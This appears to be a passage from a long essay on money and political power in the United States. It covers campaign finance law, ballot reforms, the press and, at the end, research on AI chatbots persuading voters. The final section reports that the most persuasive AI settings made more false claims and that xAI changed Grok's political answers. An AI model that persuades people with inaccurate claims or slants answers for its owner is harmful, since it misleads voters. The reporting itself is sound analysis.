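The most effective check in these years was the Senate's power to reject its own members. Frank Smith won a Senate seat in Illinois in 1926 after taking $125,000 from Samuel Insull, who owned electricity companies that Smith regulated as head of the state's commerce commission. The Senate refused to seat him. Forty years earlier it had declined even to investigate Henry Payne, so this check depended heavily on which senators were serving and how they felt about the case.

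Enforcement became stronger after the Watergate scandal revealed that Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign had taken illegal corporate money. In 1974 Congress limited contributions from individuals and groups and created the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The ban on corporate donations now had an agency to enforce it, 80 years after Root proposed such a ban.

The new system soon developed a large gap. State parties worked in both federal and state elections, and many states allowed corporate donations. In 1976 the FEC ruled that parties couldn't use corporate money for drives to register voters and get them to the polls, because the drives also helped federal candidates. Less than two years later it reversed this and let state parties pay part of the cost with corporate money. National parties then asked for and got the same permission. By the 1980 election they were collecting what became known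 as soft money from companies, unions and people who had already given the legal maximum. Congress banned the practice in 2002.

| Year | New restriction | Where much of the money went next |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | Parties may not assess federal employees | Assessments on state and city employees; donations from business |
| 1907 | Corporations may not contribute to federal campaigns | Large donations from rich individuals |
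| 1911 | Candidates for Congress may spend only a fixed amount | Committees that candidates claimed not to control |
| 1974 | Stricter limits on contributions, with an agency to enforce them | Soft money, from about 1980 |
| 2002 | National parties may not raise soft money | Outside groups, including super PACs from 2010 |

Limits on political money can work even when donors find new channels, as long as the new channels buy less influence than the old ones. A donor who pays an outside group has less control over the message than one who pays the candidate, and the candidate may be less grateful. In the contest model, the elite wins less often when each dollar buys less power, even if it keeps spending. This history therefore doesn't establish that limits are useless, because the table doesn't show how much money stopped flowing or how much less influence money bought by an indirect route.

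### *Citizens United* and later rulings

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government may not stop corporations from spending money on elections if they act independently of candidates. The ruling left in place the ban on corporations giving money directly to federal candidates. A lower court then applied the same reasoning to donors, which allowed the creation of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

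In 2011 the Supreme Court also rejected an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less to spend (OPB, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, 2026). In 2014 it struck down the cap on the total that one person could give to all federal candidates and parties.

On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Court also removed the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The limits were meant to stop a donor from evading the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party, which could spend it as the candidate wished. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the justices thought two other rules were enough to prevent this. Money that a donor directs to a candidate through a party already counts towards the cap on gifts to that candidate, and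 parties must disclose their donors.

The record of the early disclosure laws gives little reason to rely on publicity, although reports are now online and far easier to search. The larger obstacle for reformers is that the Court allows the government to limit political money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and defines corruption as the exchange of money for official acts. Most of the conversion of wealth into power described in earlier sections would fall outside that definition. Nobody proved that Ames's cheap shares bought a vote, and Hanna's donors were supporting a candidate who already agreed with them.

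Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicts that the ruling will give national parties a larger role in campaign spending. If money does move to the most convenient channel, some should now return from super PACs to the parties.

Voters have tried to restore some limits. Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* describes a Maine measure, approved by nearly 75% of voters in 2024, that capped contributions to super PACs at $5,000 a year from each donor. A federal court blocked the measure in 2025, and its defenders appealed.

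### What comparisons between states can show

Before *Citizens United*, roughly half the states banned corporations from spending independently on state elections. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner (2014) compared states with and without bans on corporate and union spending over several decades, and found that the bans had little effect on which party won or how often incumbents kept their seats. Andrew Hall (2016) studied bans on corporate contributions to candidates for state legislatures. He compared changes in states that adopted a ban with changes elsewhere, and found that Republicans won a smaller share of seats after a ban.

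The two studies may disagree because they examined different rules. A ban on contributions took away companies' usual way of supporting candidates. A ban on independent spending may have removed an option that few of them used, because companies that could give directly to candidates had little need to run their own campaigns.

The evidence is also weaker because states chose when to adopt these laws. If voters become more hostile to business, they may both elect fewer Republicans and demand a ban on corporate money, and a before-and-after comparison would then wrongly attribute the Republican losses to the ban. Similarly, when a ban follows a scandal, corruption would probably have fallen from its peak anyway. Checking that states with and without bans followed similar trends beforehand helps, but it can't rule out a change in opinion that happened at the same time as the reform. The post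 office study is more convincing because the federal government decided which cities to reform, mainly by size.

*Citizens United* gave researchers something similar, since the Court abolished the bans in about half the states at once, regardless of whether those states wanted to keep them. The economists Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) found that the ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021) compared each affected state's policies with those of a weighted combination of unaffected states that had followed a similar path before 2010. They found that the affected states went on to adopt policies more favourable to corporations.

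In both studies, some of the apparent effect of corporate money may have come from the 2010 election. Republicans did very well across the country that year, and the affected states included Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where they won control of the state government and drew new district boundaries. Gilens and his colleagues partly address this problem. They found no change in policies that matter little to corporations, and a general move to the right should have changed some of those too.

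Together these results suggest that rules on corporate money have a moderate effect on elections and policy. The results probably don't capture the whole effect. If a ruling encourages companies to spend more in every state, or makes politicians everywhere more cautious about offending them, a comparison between states will miss these changes.

### Montana's second ban

Montana has gone further than any other state in resisting *Citizens United*, and its reasons go back to the copper kings William Clark and Marcus Daly. Flathead Beacon recounts that voters responded to the copper kings' corruption by passing a 1912 law that banned corporations from spending money to influence elections. The ban didn't end the political power of Daly's old company, Anaconda, which owned most of the state's large daily newspapers until 1959. Montana's highest court upheld the law in 2011, citing this history,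 but the US Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2012 by five votes to four, without hearing oral argument.

Later that year, Montanans approved an initiative declaring that corporations are not entitled to constitutional rights, though a state has no power to decide this. A survey by Issue One (2025) found that about 72% of respondents still agreed with the initiative, but only three in ten put money in politics among their top five national issues.

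A group led by Jeff Mangan, a former state elections regulator, then tried a different legal argument. State law creates corporations and gives them all their powers, so Montana could rewrite that law to stop giving them the power to spend on elections. The state's supreme court rejected a first version, a constitutional amendment, in January 2026. The group then proposed an ordinary law, Initiative 194, which voters passed by 65% to 34% on November 3, according to *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026). The law exempts news companies and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it.

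Opponents, including the state Republican Party, sued in federal court on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. They say the law is simply a ban on speech. Tom Moore, whose work helped to inspire the initiative, replies that no court has ever required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. But the majority in *Citizens United* addressed a similar point, writing that a state can't make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages of being a corporation. The case may therefore depend on whether judges see a difference between withholding a power and taking away a right, and the present Supreme Court seems unlikely to. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, who would normally defend the law, will not do so (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*).

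Hawaii passed a similar law in May 2026, due to take effect in July 2027. Opponents sued within weeks, and Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge* (2026) describes their complaint.

If the Montana law survives, it could expose much hidden spending. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) explains that groups that conceal their donors are themselves corporations, so they would lose the power to spend too. But rich individuals could still spend their own money, a freedom the Supreme Court has protected since 1976. Clark supplied the $139,000 for his 1899 Senate campaign himself, so a ban on corporate spending wouldn't have stopped him.

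## Direct election, secret ballots, primaries and referendums: studies of their effects

In 1899 William Clark won his Senate seat with the votes of only 54 Montana legislators. They voted openly, so his agents could check that each man voted as agreed. Buying an election is easier when few people decide it and the buyer can see how they vote. Between 1888 and 1913 reformers changed both conditions by making ballots secret and giving voters decisions that had belonged to party leaders and legislators.

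### The secret ballot

Until the late 1880s, American parties printed their own ballots, often in distinctive colours, and handed them out near the polls. A party worker who had paid a man two dollars for his vote, or a foreman who had threatened his job, could watch which ballot he put in the box. (Landlords in Chile had similar control over their tenants' votes until 1958.) Americans called the new system the Australian ballot, after the colonies that invented it. The state printed a single ballot with every candidate's name, and the voter marked it alone in a booth.

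Most states adopted the secret ballot within a decade, much faster than Congress regulated railroads. Party leaders had their own reasons to go along, since printing ballots was expensive and rebels within a party could hand out fake ones with a few names changed.

The secret ballot gives vote buyers little reason to pay, because they can't check how people voted. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, reasoned that if payments had been bringing people to the polls, turnout should have fallen when the payments stopped. After controlling for other election laws, he found that the secret ballot reduced turnout by 7 percentage points.

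*Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) disputes the explanation that secrecy caused the decline in turnout. Some states used "office bloc" ballots, which grouped candidates by office, so voters had to find a name for each one. Others used "party column" ballots, which listed each party's candidates together and often let voters choose them all with one mark. Both kinds were secret, so if secrecy caused the decline, turnout should have fallen in both groups of states. In elections for governor from 1870 to 1910, turnout fell significantly in the states with office bloc ballots, and the study attributes the decline more to ballot design than to secrecy.

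The disagreement matters because the two explanations imply that different people stopped voting. A man who voted only because a party paid him was no check on the people who supplied the party's money, so losing his vote did little harm to democracy, but a man who couldn't read a long list of names in English might have known which party he wanted. Comparing ballot designs is the better test, though states that chose the harder ballot may have wanted fewer poor voters and passed other restrictions too.

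Parties and candidates also found other uses for money. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser (1981) studied newspaper reports from New York and found that after the reform, parties turned from paying supporters to vote towards paying opponents to stay at home, which parties could still easily check. *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* (Schiller and Stewart 2013) describes how Francis Newlands, who had married a banker's daughter, won a House seat in Nevada in 1892 under the new ballot law. A local operative advised him that free drinks, friendly newspaper editors and donations to other candidates on the ticket would still work. Newlands put the cost of a House race at $50,000. But free drinks secure a vote less reliably than paying a voter whose ballot the buyer can see. In Acemoglu and Robinson's contest model, the secret ballot reduces φ, the power that each dollar buys, and so makes the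 elite less likely to win.

### How reform shrank the electorate

In much of the South, the new rules were meant to reduce the number of voters. Tennessee's secret ballot law of 1889 applied at first only to the largest cities and counties, where many Black Republicans lived, and it worked as a literacy test. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a requirement that voters be able to read or explain part of the state constitution. The other southern states passed similar laws over the next two decades. Supporters often presented these laws as a cure for corruption. White Democrats had been stuffing ballot boxes and buying votes to defeat Black voters, and they argued that nobody would need to cheat once Black voters could no longer vote. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 5,320 in 1900. Many poor white men lost the vote as well.

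The economist Suresh Naidu (2012) estimated the effects of poll taxes and literacy tests by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. Each reduced turnout by 8% to 22%, and Black schools ended up with 10% to 23% fewer teachers per child. He calculated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, while landowners gained. These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the contest model, in which removing the vote wouldn't change policy because landowners would spend less on influencing it. The vote evidently gave Black southerners benefits that landowners hadn't been able to cancel with money or violence.

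Northern states used milder rules. Many required voters to register in person, though often this applied only in cities, and some tested whether voters could read English. According to the historian Alexander Keyssar, New York scheduled registration in 1908 on the Jewish Sabbath and Yom Kippur. Nationally, turnout in presidential elections fell from 79% in 1896 to 59% in 1912. Southern disfranchisement and a lack of close contests in many states also contributed to the decline, so registration's exact share is unknown.

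Rules against fraud tend to have this effect because they require voters to prove something, such as where they live or that they can read, which is hardest for people who are poor, move often or can't miss a day's work. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want a limit on railroad rates. A registration law then keeps 20 of the poorest from voting, including 16 who want the limit. Only 39 of the remaining 80 voters support it, so it fails, even though nobody has changed their mind or taken a bribe.

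In the contest model, such a law may reduce m, the citizens' average strength, as well as φ. If both fall by a fifth, the elite wins exactly as often as before. The secret ballot didn't have to reduce m, since a party-column ballot kept votes just as secret and was easier to use.

### Direct primaries

Even an honest election gives voters little power if one party always wins and a few men choose its candidates. Massachusetts and Ohio voted Republican in every presidential election from 1864 to 1908, and the Democrats were even more secure in much of the South. Party conventions picked the nominees, so a railroad on good terms with the dominant party's boss didn't need to worry much about the voters. In a direct primary, voters choose the nominee. Progressive reformers promoted primaries to weaken party elites, and almost all states used them for major federal and state offices by 1920 (Hirano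 and Snyder 2025).

Ansolabehere, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *More Democracy*, assembled primary and general election results to find out whether the new primaries were competitive. Primaries provided about a third of the serious electoral tests for statewide officeholders and about a fifth of those for US House members. About half of the primaries for governor and senator were competitive between 1910 and 1938, but competition in primaries declined sharply from the 1940s. The study suggests two possible reasons: general elections became competitive in more places, which made primaries less necessary, and holding office became a bigger electoral advantage.

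These averages may understate the value of primaries. Hirano and Snyder (2013), in *Primary Elections and the Quality of Elected Officials*, argue that primaries matter most when a safe seat has no incumbent, because the stronger party's nominee will usually win, even a bad one. A few such primaries could do more good than many in closely divided districts, where the general election already gives voters a choice.

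Hirano, Snyder and colleagues (2010), in *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress*, found little evidence that introducing primaries pushed politicians to extremes, a common complaint about primaries today. The timing doesn't fit either, since the parties began moving sharply apart only around 1980, long after primaries were introduced.

None of these studies shows whether primaries made politicians less dependent on the rich. A boss could no longer guarantee a nomination to whoever paid him, but candidates now had to reach hundreds of thousands of voters, which was expensive. In 1918 Truman Newberry's campaign spent about $195,000 to beat the carmaker Henry Ford in Michigan's Republican primary for the Senate. A jury convicted Newberry of breaking the federal spending limit, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1921, and four justices held that Congress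 had no power over primaries. Samuel Insull's $125,000 for Frank Smith in 1926 also paid for a primary campaign.

In the South, the Democratic primary usually decided who took office. Democrats in many southern states barred Black voters from it until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1944.

### Direct election of senators

Before 1913, the two houses of a state legislature voted separately for a senator. If they disagreed, they met together and voted at least once a day until somebody had a majority. Sometimes nobody got one. Delaware once went two years without any senators, according to Karol (2015), largely because a gas promoter, J. Edward Addicks, had split the state's Republicans by spending heavily while trying to win a seat.

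The House of Representatives first voted for direct election of senators in 1893. The Senate, whose members owed their positions to the old system, did not approve it until 1911, so the reform took 20 years from that first vote to ratification. Some states acted sooner. In 1908 Oregon's voters instructed their legislators to elect whichever candidate won a popular vote, and the next year a Republican legislature followed this instruction by electing a Democrat, George Chamberlain.

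Schiller and Stewart collected 577,042 votes cast by state legislators in 752 Senate elections between 1871 and 1913. In 98% of the elections, the winner came from the party that controlled the legislature, and men who had already held elective office won more than 80%. These figures suggest that parties ran the system and mostly chose experienced politicians. The cases of Payne and Clark, which suggest that Senate seats were for sale, are much narrower evidence.

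Statistics are better evidence of how often rich outsiders bought Senate seats than the cases of Payne and Clark, which are famous because they were scandalous. The Senate counted only nine bribery cases brought before it between 1866 and 1906, or roughly one for every 80 elections. Many other bribes may have stayed secret, but the steady success of career politicians makes it unlikely that most seats were bought.

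The case histories are better evidence of how money worked, because a roll call doesn't record what happened beforehand. Karol explains in his review of Schiller and Stewart's *Electing the Senate* (2014) that the majority party usually made the real decision in a meeting, and its members then had to support that choice. A Democratic legislature elected Payne, a Democrat, so he belongs to the 98% whether or not his son bribed anyone. A candidate who had paid for legislators' own campaigns would look just as ordinary in the data. Schiller and Stewart themselves rank business interests and the wealthy as the strongest influence on legislators after party bosses.

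They also argue that the Seventeenth Amendment failed to reduce the role of money, but their figures don't establish that money matters more now. They estimate that the old elections cost $12.6 million each in 2012 dollars, or $215 million a year, compared with $1.17 billion for the 2012 Senate elections. Their average comes from only three races. For one of these, Clark's in 1899, they use a reported total of over $1 million for the two main candidates, but the Senate committee found that Clark had supplied about $139,000. Adjusting for inflation also doesn't account for economic growth, and the economy was more than 25 times as large in 2012 as in 1900. Even if every race had cost only the $55,000 that Newlands spent to become a senator in 1903, Senate elections would have taken about the same share of national income then as in 2012.

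Gailmard and Jenkins (2005), in *Agency, Monitoring, and Electoral Institutions*, examined whether direct election brought senators' votes closer to what their states wanted. In their theory, state legislators watched senators closely but judged them by the legislators' own preferences. Voters would apply a better standard but pay less attention. Direct election should therefore have made senators more representative on average, while giving each more freedom to follow his own views.

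To test this, they scored senators' voting records from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and compared the scores with each state's Democratic share of the presidential vote in election years from 1872 to 2004. Before the amendment, fairly moderate states often had rather extreme senators. The published coefficients imply that senators from a state that voted 40% Democratic were about 0.17 to the right of those from a state that voted 60% Democratic. After the amendment, the gap was about 0.06. Senators from the same state also differed more from each other, as the theory predicted.

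The amendment applied to every state at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare. Gailmard and Jenkins partly made up for this by controlling for the positions of each state's House members, whom voters had always elected directly. The result held, and it also held when they looked only at the years from 1880 to 1932. This is fairly good evidence that direct election changed how senators voted, although the gap is only an indirect measure of representation. The change can't all be attributed to the amendment, because most states already had primary laws by 1910.

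A moderate senator may still depend on the wealthy, and one whom voters watch less closely may have more room to please a donor. Karol argues more directly that the amendment weakened the rich. Populists, unions, prohibitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage all wanted direct election because they had more votes than money. Under the old system, the Grange, a farmers' organisation, sent questionnaires to legislative candidates in Washington State asking whom they might support for the Senate. This gave it little leverage, since Senate candidates often came forward only after the legislative election, and more than two-thirds of legislators nationally served a single term. Karol concludes that direct election probably helped progressive and New Deal laws to pass. His explanation is plausible and fits who supported the reform, but he doesn't test it against the other causes of those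 laws.

### The initiative and referendum

The initiative lets citizens put a law of their own to a popular vote if they collect enough signatures, and the referendum lets them challenge a law the legislature has passed. South Dakota adopted both in 1898. Oregon adopted them in 1902 and used them far more. In California, reformers wanted a way to fight the Southern Pacific, Collis Huntington's old railroad, which had dominated the state's politics for decades. Hiram Johnson won the governorship in 1910 by promising to drive the company out of politics. In October 1911, voters approved the initiative and referendum, along with a procedure for removing officials before their terms ended.

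A lobbyist can't win over millions of voters with the favours that won over a legislature, but he can buy advertising, and businesses now spend more on ballot measures than any other group. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber concluded that business groups could often use money to defeat a measure but found it much harder to pass one.

John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. In a 2018 working paper, which Eyler-Driscoll summarised for ProMarket, he started with all 2,548 state initiatives from 1904 to 2017 and picked out those that would clearly have helped or hurt the energy, finance or tobacco industries. Only 19% would have helped, and 2% both helped an industry and passed. In California from 2000 to 2016, 57% of corporations' large contributions went to opposing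 ballot measures. When the legislature had proposed the measure, 98% of their money went to supporting it, which suggests that legislators rarely proposed anything big companies disliked.

Matsusaka (2023), in *Is Direct Democracy Good or Bad for Corporations and Unions?*, added evidence from share prices. Companies that had contributed to initiative campaigns had unusually high returns on election days when the initiatives failed, and unusually low returns when they passed. Investors had money at stake, so their reactions are more reliable than a researcher's opinion of whom a law would help. He found much the same pattern for unions, so initiatives seem to threaten organised interests generally.

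This evidence has some gaps. Matsusaka's earlier paper left out initiatives with unclear effects and those that set companies in the same industry against each other, which reduced the sample to 178. Eyler-Driscoll also points out that the states that adopted the initiative may already have been harder for business to control. The comparison of citizens' and legislators' proposals in California is more persuasive because both went before voters in the same state.

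Advertising can sway voters, even though businesses have a poor record with their own initiatives. Many older studies found that spending against a measure worked better than spending in its favour. *Financing Direct Democracy*, by John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser, attributes this to supporters spending most when their measure is in trouble. Heavy spending then often goes with defeat, which makes it look ineffective. The study used a method designed to isolate differences in spending that didn't depend on a measure's prospects. It found that in California from 1976 to 2004, spending had strong effects both for and against measures.

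In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that the main committee opposing it raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and that opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Estimates of the tax's revenue ranged from $30 billion to $100 billion, so the committee raised roughly 0.3% to 1.1% of the amount the tax was expected to bring in.

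The tax lost by 52.9% to 47.1%. An October poll had found 45% in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided, so most of the late shift was towards "no". An expensive campaign could have caused this, but undecided voters often reject ballot measures anyway, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the tax. Voters weren't simply against taxing the rich, since they approved a tax on high incomes at the same election, as Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) report in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*.

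The billionaires also passed an initiative of their own, which businesses had rarely managed in the elections Matsusaka studied. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. It won just over 51% of the vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. Because the ban is part of the state constitution, voters would have to amend the constitution again before California could tax wealth. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires put $159 million into supporting the measure. In advertisements supported by a firefighters' union, the campaign told voters that it would protect their pensions and retirement accounts.

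## Who shapes public opinion: newspapers then, AI systems now

The billionaires who backed Proposition 42 reached voters through advertisements, and most people know that an advertiser wants something from them. Owning a source of news gives a rich person less obvious influence, because readers rarely notice when an editor has left out a story. In 1870 most American newspapers were loyal to a political party and covered the news accordingly. By 1920 far fewer were, and the reasons for the change bear on whether AI companies will have to treat their users fairly.

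### How newspapers became independent

In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006), Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin studied daily papers in about 150 large American cities. In 1870, 89% of them openly supported the Republicans or the Democrats. Some took money directly from a party, and others relied on government printing contracts or on the party giving their editor a job, such as postmaster. By 1920, 62% of the papers called themselves independent, up from 11%, and the independents' share of circulation had risen from 26% to 73%.

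These totals include papers that called themselves "independent Republican" or "independent Democratic". Without those papers, independents had 44% of circulation in 1920, down from 51% in 1880. On this stricter measure, the whole shift in readership to independents took place in the 1870s. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* describes how scholars disagree about when papers broke with the parties. The choice of measure may be part of the reason they disagree.

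Gentzkow and colleagues think independence spread because it became profitable. Wood-pulp paper helped cut the real price of newsprint by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. Faster presses cut equipment costs per page to about a fifteenth of their 1870 level by 1890. Daily circulation grew from 2.6 million copies in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Advertisers, who mostly wanted a large audience, supplied half of newspapers' income in 1880 and 64% in 1910.

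In a simplified version of their model, an owner weighs the profit from a story against its political cost. Suppose a story attracts C extra readers, each of whom brings in a in advertising and costs c in paper and ink. If printing the story would cost the owner L, through a lost bribe or harm to his party, he prints it when

C × (a − c) > L

If a scandal attracts 10,000 extra readers at a profit of one cent each, printing it earns a newspaper's owner $100, so a party could suppress it by paying the owner $200. If the city grows until the same scandal attracts 30,000 extra readers, printing it earns $300, so the owner turns down the $200 and prints it.

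The evidence mostly fits. Independent papers had a larger share of readers in bigger cities and gained most in the cities that grew fastest. Population growth accounts for about a third of the total rise. Petrova (2009) found that papers were more likely to be independent where advertising brought in more money. The result was much the same when she used only differences in advertising rates caused by local rules on billboards and newspaper distribution, which makes it less likely that independent-minded towns simply attracted more advertisers.

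Economics can't be the whole explanation, though. Even on the broad measure, independents' share of circulation fell from 53% in 1880 to 42% in 1900, even though paper was getting cheaper and cities were growing. Readers' disgust with the parties probably mattered too, since the share of papers that called themselves independent rose most in the 1870s, after the Grant administration's scandals, and in the 1910s, at the height of Progressive reform.

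Gentzkow and colleagues examined newspaper coverage of two scandals fifty years apart, with seventeen papers in each sample, to find out whether independence changed what people read. After the New York *Sun* published Oakes Ames's letter about Crédit Mobilier shares in September 1872, four of the eight papers that supported President Grant did not report the letter that month. The other four reported it about two weeks late. These eight papers used "lie" or a similar word an average of 1.6 times in the opening paragraphs of their articles, compared with 0.3 times in papers that opposed Grant.

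The second scandal, Teapot Dome, began in 1922, when the public learned that Interior Secretary Albert Fall had leased naval oil reserves to private companies. The heads of two of these companies had lent him money. By then the insults had disappeared from news reports, but three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others printed only one of the eight main facts.

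Party papers had become more polite but not much more willing to embarrass their own side. Readers were better informed largely because they could buy an independent paper instead. In 1870, 78% of large cities with a daily paper had no independent one, and by 1920 that share had fallen to about 15%. The study looks at only two scandals, both involving Republicans, and doesn't measure whether the new press reduced corruption.

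### Muckrakers and self-interested owners

The most famous exposés of the Progressive Era appeared in cheap national magazines such as *McClure's*, which also depended on advertising revenue. In 1906, Theodore Roosevelt criticized their writers as "muckrakers".

The law these journalists most clearly influenced was the Meat Inspection Act. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book in February 1906. Roosevelt sent investigators to the Chicago slaughterhouses, they confirmed much of what Sinclair had described, and the act became law on June 30. Sinclair had wanted to win sympathy for the workers, but Congress protected consumers. The meatpackers also got the Treasury to pay for the inspections. The food and drug law, which Law and Libecap also credit partly to journalists, passed on the same day.

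The case is weaker for other laws. Ray Stannard Baker began a series on the railroads in *McClure's* seven months before the Hepburn Act of 1906, but Roosevelt had already asked Congress for power over rates in 1904. In March 1906 *Cosmopolitan* began David Graham Phillips's "The Treason of the Senate", which portrayed senators as servants of big business. Direct election of senators took another seven years, and the House had first voted for it in 1893. The muckrakers seem to have shortened the last stage of reforms that already had organised supporters and a draft bill.

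*Cosmopolitan* belonged to William Randolph Hearst, the heir to a mining fortune. He used his newspapers to promote his political career, and they helped him win a seat in the House in 1902. In 1906 he ran for governor of New York and lost to Charles Evans Hughes, the lawyer who had questioned the insurance executives. Rival papers opposed Hearst throughout the campaign.

Other owners had business interests to protect. In 1905 Harrison Gray Otis's *Los Angeles Times* urged voters to approve bonds for an aqueduct. Otis belonged to a group of investors in San Fernando Valley land that would become far more valuable once water arrived. Hearst's *Los Angeles Examiner* exposed the investment before the vote, but the city did need water, and the bonds passed overwhelmingly. In the newspaper model, L for Otis included the expected profit on his land, far more than any single story could earn in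 extra sales. Commercial pressure to report honestly is therefore weakest for owners with large interests outside the news business, and most of the people who control leading AI systems have such interests.

### Berlusconi's television

It is hard to tell from newspaper histories whether an owner changed votes, because readers choose papers they already agree with. Italian television offers better evidence. Silvio Berlusconi built the country's largest private network, later called Mediaset, in the early 1980s, about a decade before he entered politics. Some towns received its signal several years before others, partly because hills blocked it.

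Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) compared these towns and found that those with early access gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, the first time he ran. The effect persisted through five elections, although his channels had shown almost nothing but entertainment in their early years. It was concentrated among heavy viewers who had been young children or already fairly old when the channels arrived. Those exposed as children grew up with weaker reading and maths skills and less interest in civic life. Older viewers got used to the channels and kept watching when the channels later added news that favoured their owner.

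Guglielmo Barone, Francesco D'Acunto and Gaia Narciso (2015) studied Italy's switch to digital television between 2008 and 2012, which gave households about ten times as many free channels and happened on different dates in different areas. The vote for Berlusconi's coalition fell by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points where the switch had already happened. Berlusconi was by then prime minister and also had influence over public television, so viewers without digital channels had few alternatives. The effect is large and comes mostly from one regional election, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. But the result supports what the American press data suggest, that competing sources can weaken an owner's influence even if he keeps everything he owns.

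### How well AI persuades

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, whereas a television channel broadcasts one message to everyone. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 American citizens talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants knew it would try to persuade them. The chatbot shifted support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 (Bailey and Torres, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025). On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where fewer people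 had firm opinions, the effect exceeded ten points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive, using 76,977 responses in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

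For small models, special training made more difference than size. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Many campaigns may therefore be able to get a persuasive model, which counts against the fear that only the richest companies will have one.

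The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that all the techniques combined had an effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of the factual claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model they told to make things up was no more persuasive. Models that make many claims get more of them wrong.

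In the newest experiments, AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched 6,923 people with AI systems or with these experts, who included four world champion debaters. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and made it write shorter messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage evidently came from how much information it could supply, and participants were very poor at telling true claims from false ones.

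When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

Opinions also don't reliably predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in a first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in a second. The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A rich donor may therefore gain more by getting supporters to act than by converting opponents.

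Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also used AI for conventional advertising. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke words that the real Schumer had said to a print reporter. AI makes such advertisements cheaper to produce, but campaigns must still pay for airtime, and Vargiu and Nai point out that a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect is less than one percentage point of the vote. Opponents and reporters can also see a public video and correct it, but they have much less chance to answer the text conversations that campaigns have reportedly begun to hold with voters through AI.

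### Who decides what a model says

AI companies can already change how their systems answer political questions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began to publish them. That June, Musk objected publicly to an answer from Grok about political violence and promised to fix it. The *New York Times* put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by July the company's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. This is good evidence that an owner can steer a model, but it doesn't show whether any users changed their minds.

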